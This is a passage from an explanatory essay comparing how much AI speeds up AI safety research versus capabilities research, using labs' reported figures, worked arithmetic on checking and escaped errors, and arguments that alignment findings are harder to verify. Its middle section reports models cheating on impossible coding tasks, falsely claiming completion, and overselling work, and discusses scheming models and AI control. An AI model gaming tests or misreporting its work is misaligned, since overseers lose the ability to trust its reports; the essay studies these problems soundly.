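McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands on the threshold. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the fastest earlier pace, the period it covers, and the result under several assumptions about task difficulty.

### Shares of research and automated interns

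Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads. In September 2026, it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of projects that AI leads doesn't determine how much research speeds up. Suppose a company's staff used to complete 100 projects a month. If Claude now leads 26 of the 100 and the staff don't use the time they save, output is unchanged. If the staff still lead 100 projects and Claude leads another 35, Claude's share is again 26 per cent but output has risen by 35 per cent. If AI has also made the staff twice as fast at their own projects, they might lead 200 while Claude leads 70, and output would be 2.7 times as high. The index therefore measures who does the work more than how fast it goes. thezvi quotes an extrapolation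 by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Even if the trend continues that far, the date doesn't determine how much faster the company's models would be improving.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

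According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. The speedup depends on how long those interventions took. Suppose a task would take a researcher 20 hours by hand, and 60 per cent of successful attempts need help. If the help takes one hour, people spend an average of 0.6 hours per success. If it takes ten hours, the average is six hours and the speedup can't be more than 3.3. These averages leave out the time people spend writing instructions, checking results and dealing with failed attempts, so a count of successful tasks doesn't measure how much researcher time the intern saves.

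### A yardstick for safety research

Anthropic's benchmark index and its doubling threshold concern capabilities, but a company could fairly easily apply some of the other yardsticks to safety research. For example, METR's data from Anthropic included self-reported uplift by team, which could show whether safety teams report smaller gains than teams that train models. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's planned AI researcher is meant to work on deep learning and alignment, so OpenAI could report separately how often it needs human help with each.

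The pace of safety research is harder to measure because the models change along with the safety methods, so a company can't just check whether each new model misbehaves less than the last. Suppose the best methods of 2025 removed half of the bad behaviour from a 2025 model, and the best methods of 2026 remove half of it from a 2026 model. The methods might be no better, or they might have improved a great deal while the models became harder to control.

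To tell these apart, a company could keep a fixed set of older models and apply each year's best methods to them. If the 2026 methods removed 80 per cent of the bad behaviour from the 2025 model, safety research would have made progress. The company could also apply the 2025 methods to the 2026 model, to see how much safety would have declined without new research. Both comparisons need tests that the people and agents who developed the methods have never seen. They would also have the same problem of scale as a capabilities index. And they would cover only the kinds of bad behaviour that someone can already measure, while much safety work is too fuzzy to grade this way.

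The same researcher uplift could also speed up safety research more than capabilities research if safety research depends less on compute. With an invented labour exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would make safety research 2.3 times as fast instead of 1.77 times. But safety research would then gain less from each year's growth in compute. With compute entering as $C^{0.2}$, tripling it would make safety research only 1.25 times as fast, compared with 1.64 times for capabilities research.

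A company also needs to know whether its safety work finishes in time, which a ratio of speedups can't show. Suppose a company trains a much more capable model every twelve months, and its safety team takes ten months to test each one and fix the problems it finds. If capabilities progress becomes twice as fast, the next model arrives after six months. The safety team must work at least 1.67 times as fast to finish before then. At 1.5 times, it takes 6.7 months, and the company has to wait or release the model with some of the work undone. A company could record both times directly, along with how many of the fixes still work when someone else tests them.

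## One safety task and one capabilities task under all four definitions

Suppose an AI company has two teams, each with a task that takes a researcher 40 hours without AI. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

The capabilities team has to cut the time it takes to train a small model to a set loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. An AI draft is a modified training program with measurements of its speed. The researcher spends 8 hours getting a draft and 2 hours checking it, which only requires rerunning the training and timing it. Seventy per cent of the drafts are right. The check catches every wrong one, and the researcher then does the task by hand.

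The safety team has a test of whether a model deceives its users, and has to show that the test still works in situations outside its test set. Getting a draft of the argument from the AI takes 4 hours, and checking it takes another 4. 40 per cent of drafts are right. The researcher checks a draft by reading the argument and looking for situations it overlooks, which catches a quarter of the wrong drafts. The researcher redoes those by hand and accepts all the others.

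Assume for now that work done by hand is always right. If $s$ is the share of wrong drafts that the check catches, the formula for reviewing and redoing drafts becomes

$$T_1 = P + V + (1-p)\,s\,H$$

because the researcher redoes only the drafts that fail the check. The capabilities task takes 8 + 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 hours on average. The safety task takes 4 + 4 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 40 = 14 hours. Out of 100 safety results that the team accepts, 40 are good drafts, 15 are wrong drafts that someone caught and redid, and 45 are wrong.

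Expert reviewers have caught only slightly more than the quarter of errors assumed here. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review, describes a trial in which researchers planted nine major errors in papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, or about 30 per cent. The trial used medical papers, not AI safety research, so it only makes the invented figure believable.

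### Four speedups for each team

| Definition | Safety | Capabilities | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output volume (drafts) | 10 | 5 | Safety |
| Apparent time to completion | 2.86 | 1.82 | Safety |
| Fixed-time quality gain (as a ratio) | 1.30 | 1.82 | Capabilities |
| True findings per hour | 1.57 | 1.82 | Capabilities |

Output volume depends only on the hours it takes to get a draft. In 40 hours the safety team can produce ten drafts instead of one, and the capabilities team five. The safety team would then need another 40 hours to check its ten drafts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a real backlog of this kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had notes, papers and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review.

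The second row divides 40 hours by the average time with AI. This overstates the safety team's speedup, because 45 per cent of the results it calls finished don't meet the quality bar. Under a strict fixed-quality definition, the team would have to redo every wrong draft, which would bring the time to 8 + 0.6 × 40 = 32 hours and the speedup to 1.25. The capabilities figure doesn't need this correction.

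For fixed-time quality, suppose that quality is proportional to time raised to the power $b$, where $b$ is 0.25 for the safety task and 1 for the capabilities task. A time speedup of $g$ then multiplies quality by $g^b$, so at a given deadline the safety team's work is $2.86^{0.25}$, or 1.30, times as good, and the capabilities team's work is 1.82 times as good. The safety figure is generous because it uses the apparent speedup of 2.86. A speedup of 1.57 would give 1.12.

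A true finding is an accepted result that is correct, so a perfect independent check would validate it. The safety team gets 0.55 true findings from 14 hours of work, or one every 25.5 hours, compared with one every 40 hours without AI. The capabilities team gets one every 22 hours.

A manager who compared drafts or timesheets, which are available by the end of the week, would conclude that AI helps safety research more, and might let the capabilities team move faster as a result. Counting only correct results would show that AI helps capabilities research more, but the manager would need to know about the 45 wrong results, which by assumption nobody in the team has noticed.

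### What an escaped error costs

True findings per hour still does not distinguish a wrong result from a missing one. If each escaped error adds $c$ hours later on, the safety task takes $14 + 0.45c$ hours in total.

| Hours each escaped error costs | Total hours per safety task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2.86 |
| 18 | 22 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 32 | 1.25 |
| 58 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 59 | 0.68 |

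If each escaped error takes 18 hours to deal with, the safety team loses its lead over the capabilities team. At 40 hours, the time it takes to redo the task by hand, the safety team's speedup falls to the strict figure of 1.25. At 58 hours, AI saves no time. AI therefore slows the safety task down only if an escaped error takes more than 18 hours beyond the redo. (This matches the first threshold only by coincidence.) That isn't much, since three colleagues who each lose a day to a test they wrongly trusted would use it up.

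The 58 hours is Lijo's break-even defect cost. In the terms of the example,

$$c^{*} = \frac{H - P - V - (1-p)\,s\,H}{(1-p)(1-s)}$$

The capabilities task has no break-even cost because no errors escape the check. AI makes the work faster and no worse, so the company can adopt it there without estimating the harm from mistakes. Even if the check caught only 95 per cent of wrong drafts, the break-even cost would be 1,240 hours. Lijo deliberately sets no standard value for the harm from an error, since a wrong figure in a board memo does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide. For the safety task, the harm would depend on who used the result. A faulty deception test does little harm if nobody relies on it, but one that helps a company decide to release a model could do damage that can't sensibly be measured in researcher hours.

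A busy team can lose time before errors reach the break-even cost. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks arrive at random and wait for its attention, and whose unnoticed errors come back to it as rework. If tasks arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and each takes a time $T$ in all, the average wait before the team starts on one is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[T^2]}{2\,(1 - \lambda E[T])}$$

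where $E$ stands for an average. Because the formula squares the times, a few very long tasks lengthen the wait far more than they lengthen the average task. Suppose a safety task arrives every 50 hours on average, and each escaped error costs the same researcher 55 hours. Without AI, every task takes 40 hours and waits 80. With AI, 40 per cent of tasks take 8 hours, 15 per cent take 48 and 45 per cent take 63. The average task takes slightly less than before, 38.75 hours, but the average wait rises to 96 hours. For waiting time the break-even cost is about 52 hours instead of 58.

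Their model also implies that overloaded reviewers will rationally check fewer drafts, and check them less thoroughly, because every hour of checking delays other tasks. The safety team would then catch a smaller share of errors, which would make its timesheets look better.

### Why catching more errors lowers the rate

Suppose the safety team finds a much better check that takes the same 4 hours.

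| Wrong drafts caught | Hours per task | Accepted results that are wrong | Apparent speedup | Speedup in true findings | Speedup if an escaped error costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 60% | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 14 | 45% | 2.86 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 20 | 30% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 26 | 15% | 1.54 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 32 | 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Perfect checking eliminates the team's wrong results but cuts its speedup in true findings from 1.57 to 1.25. The team would score highest on this measure by not checking at all. Without the 4 hours of checking, it would produce 0.4 true findings every 4 hours, a speedup of 4, but 60 per cent of its results would be wrong.

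Before redoing any work, the team gets 0.4 true findings from 8 hours, or one every 20 hours. Redoing a wrong draft takes 40 hours and yields one more true finding, so each redo lowers the team's average rate. Redoing also lowers the capabilities team's rate, which would be 2.8 instead of 1.82 if its check caught nothing. In general, catching errors lowers the rate whenever $p$ is greater than $(P+V)/H$. This is also the condition, given earlier, for AI to save any time when every wrong draft gets caught. So the count of true findings favours catching fewer errors when AI is worth using.

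Psychologists use the same quantity, called the rate correct score, when they time people on simple tasks. It is the share of correct answers divided by the average response time. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* warns that under some conditions the score barely changes when people trade accuracy for speed. It also discusses an alternative that multiplies the error rate by the ratio of the two standard deviations and adds the result to the response time. This alternative penalizes errors, but the size of the penalty depends on how widely times and errors vary in the data, not on how much harm an error does.

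Tests of language models have a similar fault. A grader that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else never rewards a model for expressing uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave even minimal credit for doing so.

The fix is to subtract a penalty for each false finding. If a false finding cancels $w$ true ones, the safety team's score per task is $0.55 - 0.45w$ with its present check and 1 with a perfect check. After dividing by hours, the perfect check gives the larger speedup when $w$ is above 0.25. If a false finding cancels a whole true one ($w = 1$), the speedup is 0.29 with the present check and 1.25 with the perfect one. Choosing $w$ is a judgement about harm, and teams can disagree about it. But leaving it out sets it to zero, which is hard to defend for a result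 that other people will build on.

### When the ranking reverses

Write $g$ for a task's apparent speedup and $y$ for the share of accepted results that are right. The speedup in true findings is then $y \times g$. Task A leads task B on the clock but trails it in true findings when

$$1 < \frac{g_A}{g_B} < \frac{y_B}{y_A}$$

In the example, the safety team's speedup in time is 2.86/1.82 = 1.57 times the capabilities team's, but the capabilities team's accuracy is 1/0.55 = 1.82 times the safety team's, so the capabilities team ranks higher once accuracy is counted.

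**Error rates.** A wrong draft adds time only if someone catches it. If neither team's check caught anything, the time taken would not depend on how often the AI was wrong, and the team with the worse drafts could finish first by getting them a little sooner. But different error rates alone don't put one team ahead on time and the other ahead on true findings. With the same hours and the same check, the team with more accurate drafts leads on both, so the less accurate team has to be quicker at something else to lead on time.

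Two teams with equally accurate drafts and equally long checks can still differ in how many errors the checks find. The team with the weaker check will look faster when measured by time and, as long as AI is worth using, by true findings as well. It falls behind only if the measure penalizes escaped errors. With times like those in the example, the penalty per error must exceed the 40 hours that a redo would have taken.

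In the original comparison, the safety team leads on time but trails in true findings if its check catches between 7 and 58 per cent of wrong drafts. Above 58 per cent, it redoes so much work that the capabilities team leads on both measures. Below 7 per cent, the safety team leads on both, which is the carelessness problem again.

The safety team's choice of checking tool could move it across that boundary. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst caught 30. If those catch rates carried over, the safety team's apparent speedup would be 2.63 with the worst system, which is higher than the capabilities team's, and 1.60 with the best, which is lower. All the systems combined caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something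 from a paper. This is worrying for the safety task, where the typical fault is a kind of situation that nobody thought to include.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also reduce speedup because rejecting a correct draft causes an unnecessary 40-hour redo. If both teams' checks also rejected one correct draft in ten, the capabilities team's speedup would fall from 1.82 to 1.61, and the safety team's speedup in true findings would fall from 1.57 to 1.41. The capabilities team loses more because more of its drafts are correct.

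**Slopes of the quality-time curve.** The team that leads on the clock can trail in fixed-time quality with no errors at all. Task A, with the larger $g$, has the smaller quality gain when

$$\frac{b_B}{b_A} > \frac{\ln g_A}{\ln g_B}$$

For speedups of 2.86 and 1.82, the right-hand side is 1.76. The capabilities exponent in the example is four times the safety exponent, well above that threshold, so the order reverses. But this reversal is the easiest to produce artificially. If the safety team reported the fourth power of its quality score, its exponent would become 1, its quality ratio would become 2.86, and it would be ahead again. Ranking teams by fixed-time quality makes sense only if their scores measure something the company values on a common scale, and it is hard to see what that scale would be for a training run and a deception test.

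**Errors in unassisted work.** The examples so far assume that work done by hand is always right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 apparent mistakes per paper, with at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. People examined 316 of these and agreed that 263 were real mistakes. Many mistakes don't change a paper's conclusion, so the share of results that are wrong must be lower than 99 per cent, but it is surely above zero.

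If only 80 per cent of unassisted safety results are right, while all unassisted capabilities results are right because they are confirmed with a clock, the safety team's speedup in true findings rises from 1.57 to 1.86, just ahead of the capabilities team's 1.82. The safety team moves back ahead whenever fewer than about 82 per cent of its unassisted results are right. The break-even time lost to an escaped error also rises, from 58 hours to 93. Both increases come from the worse unassisted baseline, not from any change in the AI, which now adds only 28 wrong results per hundred.

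AI can also reduce errors while making work slower. In one trial that Lijo lists, doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5 per cent higher on reasoning. A tool like that is worth using only if the mistakes it prevents are serious enough to justify the extra time.

### The same numbers with the labels exchanged

In the reverse case, the safety team has the task with the good check. It has to train a small model out of a known bad habit, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and hidden tests show whether the method worked. This is close to what Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did. The capabilities team has to decide whether a change that helps a small model will also help a model a thousand times larger. The only way to test this directly is to pay for the larger training run, so the researcher reads the AI's argument and looks for flaws.

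The two teams swap drafting times, checking times, error rates and catch rates. The quality exponents stay at 0.25 for safety and 1 for capabilities.

| Definition | Safety, well tested | Capabilities, poorly tested | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output volume (drafts) | 5 | 10 | Capabilities |
| Apparent time to completion | 1.82 | 2.86 | Capabilities |
| Fixed-time quality gain (as a ratio) | 1.16 | 2.86 | Capabilities |
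| True findings per hour | 1.82 | 1.57 | Safety |

The capabilities team now looks faster by output volume and by time to a fixed quality, but 45 per cent of its accepted results are wrong, and its true findings grow more slowly than the safety team's. These three measures depend on which team has the drafts and the check. Fixed-time quality still favours the same team because it depends on the slopes, which were not exchanged. Exchanging the slopes as well would give 1.82 for safety and 1.30 for capabilities, the reverse of the first table.

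Calling the safety task "well tested" is still an assumption. Chen and colleagues caution that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A method can pass every hidden test and still be wrong about what the team cares about. If the check caught 90 per cent of wrong drafts instead of all of them, the safety task would take 20.8 hours and 3 per cent of accepted results would be wrong. The break-even point would then be 640 hours lost per error.

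Real teams have some tasks of each kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Suppose 70 per cent of a safety team's tasks are like the poorly checked one and 30 per cent are like the well-checked one, and a capabilities team has the opposite mix. The safety team's apparent speedup is 2.44 and the capabilities team's is 2.04. Counting only true findings, the safety team's speedup is 1.67 and the capabilities team's is 1.77. These gaps are smaller than those between the two single tasks, and 1.67 and 1.77 would be impossible to tell apart in practice. However, 32 per cent of the safety team's accepted results would be wrong, compared with 14 per cent of the capabilities team's.

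## Whether safety findings are harder to check than capabilities findings

In the example of the two teams, the teams' ranking by number of true findings depended on which had the better check. Several researchers argue that real safety findings are harder to check than capabilities findings. Others reply that the difficulty depends more on the kind of task than on the field.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

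Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks include proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no clear test, so reasonable experts may disagree.

Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but anyone can see whether an AI system got it right. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, which physicists widely accepted without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Asking more physicists in 1880 wouldn't have helped, because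 most of them shared the mistake.

One project can raise questions that differ in how hard they are to check. Suppose researchers test whether a model deceives its users. The question of whether the test code runs has a clear yes-or-no answer. The clarity of the write-up is a fuzzier question, but still easy to judge. It is hard to judge whether a good result means that the model will also be honest when it works unsupervised, and reviewers may err in the same direction.

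Checking catches nearly all wrong drafts on tasks with clear success criteria. It catches fewer on hard-to-supervise tasks, and the team can't easily measure how many fewer, because that would take better judges than the team has.

### Why safety research may contain more hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research because it is hard to measure whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A capabilities team can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. An alignment team wants to know whether a model will misbehave once it is in a position to do serious harm, but the team can't put the model in that position to find out. It relies on stand-in measures, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well these measures predict what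 the model would do in that position.

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned about a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the estimate could still be confident and badly wrong.

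Even if every safety finding is sound, people could combine them badly. Imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't scheming, all based on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50 per cent beforehand, a model that isn't scheming always passes each paper's test, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 9 per cent. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

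AI could strengthen these correlations, since agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers and shared methods also create correlation.

AI errors may also tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being checked for scheming.

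Other sciences also contain hidden errors, but later work usually exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the errors in its safety assessment.

Much of this argument concerns future systems. The evidence offered that the problem has already begun comes from AI companies' own tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Ryan Greenblatt similarly reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that, in his experience, AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is decent evidence that AI errors become more misleading as tasks get harder. It doesn't show a difference between safety and capabilities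 research, because coding tasks are common in both.

### Results that nobody can test safely

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives a reason why safety findings may be inherently harder to check than capabilities findings. The most direct test of a result is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but could kill one of them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show how a person would respond.

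In capabilities research, companies can move gradually towards more direct tests. A research idea may be hard to judge at first, but eventually it either improves benchmark scores or doesn't. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a good document about company culture, eventually affects profits. These direct tests may cost money or cause legal trouble, but the company survives to learn from them. In alignment, nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and then adjust its training after the catastrophe. Safer tests, such as asking people whether a piece of alignment research looks good, may reward the wrong thing.

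Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and direct. The argument that safety findings are harder to check is weaker for today's models because their failures often do limited harm, so companies can observe many of them in ordinary use. It gets stronger as systems become more capable.

### What the four definitions would reveal

The table shows whether each definition of speedup would reveal these problems.

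| Problem | Output volume | Time to a fixed quality | Quality in a fixed time | Validated findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stand-in measure is a poor guide | No | No, if it also sets the quality bar | No, because the score still rises | Only if the check uses a different measure |
| Reviewers miss typical AI errors | No | No, and the work looks faster | No, if the same reviewers mark it | Only if the checkers are better than those reviewers |
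| Findings share a wrong assumption | No | No | No | No, if each finding is sound on its own terms |
| Nobody can test the result safely | No | There is no speedup to calculate | There is no quality to measure | Yes, because the finding never gets counted |

Missed errors can have a large effect on time. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI drafts contain an error, 20 of them obvious and 10 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, so they catch 19 and miss 11. The developer then trains the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, which reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch. That leaves 2 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones, and reviewers now catch only 2.7 of these 11 on average.

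In the earlier safety example, getting and checking a draft took 8 hours and redoing it took 40. With those hours, the average task falls from 15.6 hours to 9.1 and the apparent speedup rises from 2.6 to 4.4, but escaped errors fall only from 11 to 8.3 per hundred drafts.

Training on approval makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but it doesn't necessarily create new ones, and in these figures fewer errors escaped review than before. Reviewed AI research would get worse only if the AI also learned new ways to look right, or if reviewers became less careful. Reviewers who find fewer than three faults in a hundred drafts could easily conclude that they are wasting their time.

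Counting validated findings helps with the first two problems if the check is independent. A team that improves its score on an honesty benchmark and then validates the result on the same benchmark will count any failures the benchmark misses as successes. But even perfect checks of individual findings wouldn't reveal a shared wrong assumption, since the mistake is in how people combine the findings.

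### Scoring ten research areas

In January 2026, one forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research would first become ten times faster, meaning that one year with AI would bring as much progress as ten years with the tools of the time. The forecaster scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up more easily. The scores combined the forecaster's own judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

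The overall score is a weighted average of seven factors. Feedback quality (how easily people can tell success from failure) and how much labour rather than compute limits progress each have a weight of 2.5. The others are how much the work depends on engineering rather than insight (1.5), how short the tasks are (1), how much companies want to automate the area (0.5), how little a scheming AI could sabotage it (0.4) and how much data is available (0.2).

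| Area | Feedback quality | Limited by labour, not compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work that is too hard for them) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
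| **Capabilities** | | | |
| Pre-training methods | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Post-training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Training data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Agent software | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. The forecaster concluded that most capabilities areas would become ten times faster before safety research did, with pre-training as the exception because it needs so much compute.

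That conclusion depends almost entirely on feedback quality. Without that factor, the averages are nearly equal, at 6.02 for capabilities and 5.94 for safety. The scores also vary more within each field than between them. The best and worst areas are 1.9 points apart in safety and 2.0 points apart in capabilities, while the two fields' overall averages differ by 1.24.

The forecaster spent about a week on the assessment and called the model highly uncertain. The scores are opinions, and those of the three chatbots are hardly independent because the chatbots were trained on much of the same text. The scores also don't measure speedup under any of the four definitions. The forecast assumes that poor feedback slows research down, whereas in the two-team example poor checking made research look faster. Even if the forecast is right, a staff survey could find that safety teams report the larger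 speedup.

Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- **Capabilities research may also run out of good measures.** One reader pointed out that if an AI can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better takes a very long time. Developers then have to make the tests faster or find a cheaper stand-in. The reader made exceptions for training efficiency, where the model's abilities stay the same, and for pre-training, where developers can measure how well a model predicts text. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled already has a related limit, since it rests on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.
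- **AI systems may not scheme.** The same reader thought the model should allow for this possibility. The forecaster replied that removing the factor didn't change the conclusion. The averages become 6.34 and 5.40.
- **Some work needs quantity more than quality.** Another reader noted that AI control researchers can use large numbers of mediocre examples of an AI inserting a backdoor into code, while mediocre ideas about pre-training are probably not worth much. The forecaster agreed that this matters. For such work, output volume is a better measure of speedup than it is elsewhere.

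### Differences within each field

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people evaluate research in three main ways. In "number go up" work, they look at a score. In normal science, they run experiments, interpret the results and test the interpretation with more experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

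Safety research and capabilities research both contain the first two kinds. A safety team can try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on tests, which is as easy to score as a benchmark. A capabilities team has to decide which experiments are worth running and what a surprising result means, and it has no score to settle those questions at the time. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate most experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He worries most about conceptual work, such as theories of how an AI might become dangerous or the overall case that a system is safe. He also hopes that automated experimental research could help test better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

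In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) similarly distinguishes between experiments, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He recommends tracking them separately because they need different things from automation and hidden flaws in the AI doing them could cause different amounts of damage.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He lists several areas of alignment research where progress is already measurable, including weak-to-strong supervision and automated searches for misbehaviour. He also says that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste, a feel for which ideas are worth pursuing, so automating the engineering would help a great deal.

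Under Amdahl's formula, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits that help. If taste takes 5 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the research is 6.9 times faster overall and taste takes about a third of the researcher's time. Leike also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied that these judgements can't be separated from the rest of the work. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and people can't double-check every choice. Leike answered that most of these choices don't matter much, and people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. Another reader objected that the score used for weak-to-strong supervision doesn't measure the hard part of the problem.

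Automated safety research has so far succeeded most clearly on tasks with scores. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, and Chen and colleagues say this work was comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark determined whether a fix worked. Tests can measure common failures, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research as a whole is "enormously challenging".

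One safety researcher's revised estimate allows an unusually direct comparison between kinds of task. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* estimates that better tools for existing models could speed up an interpretability project by 3 to 5 times, compared with a year earlier. Much of the work consisted of trying many settings on toy models, with fairly concrete measures of success. Two months later, the project had moved to real models, where experiments took more than three hours instead of less than one and the measures were less clear, and the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. These are one person's guesses about tools that didn't exist yet, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such guesses can be. But the field, project and researcher were the same, so the change must have come from the kind of work.

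Capabilities work also varies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing code to run models for users. Agents did worst at writing this code even though tests can check much of it, so a task can be easy to check and still hard for AI to do.

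Studies of reviewing also find that interpretation is the hard part to check, whatever the field. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors planted in a manuscript, and 68 per cent didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In a study of 72 student research projects, AI reviewers likewise caught technical, code and data problems reliably but missed problems of interpretation and context. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents complete the engineering for two AI papers but fail on the open-ended part, although they caution that faster AI development may not require AI to do such work alone.

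Most of the evidence therefore concerns kinds of task rather than the two fields. It is plausible that safety research contains more tasks that are hard to check, but nobody has counted. Griffin is the exception, arguing that the final outcome can be tested in capabilities research but may never be testable in safety research.

Some of the difference may also come from where people have put their effort. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, notes that AI companies already have benchmarks for automating capabilities research and can buy training tasks for it, and urges safety researchers to build their own. Candidates include resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it. But frmsaul doubts that every problem can be scored. One of the hardest is whether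 a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### What a direct comparison would need

A limited search found no study that measured safety research and capabilities research with the same definition of speedup. The tracking that Chan and colleagues recommend is only a proposal. OpenAI's November report includes measures of uplift across research domains. These would allow a fair comparison only if work in every domain had to meet the same quality standard. The report also says that staff time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, through hiring and transfers. This increase in effort doesn't show how much AI helped.

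Around November 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said in a survey that they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. In a survey OpenAI published a year later, its researchers answered roughly the same question and said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team to keep coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, these answers imply that the tools multiply output by 1.1 to 1.3 in the first survey and by 1.7 in the second. But AI improved a great deal between the surveys, and OpenAI surveyed researchers in general, so the gap is almost no evidence of a difference between safety and capabilities research.

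A proper comparison would randomly assign real tasks from safety and capabilities research to be done with or without AI, and count all the hours spent, including those spent checking the results. It would also need three things that existing studies lack.

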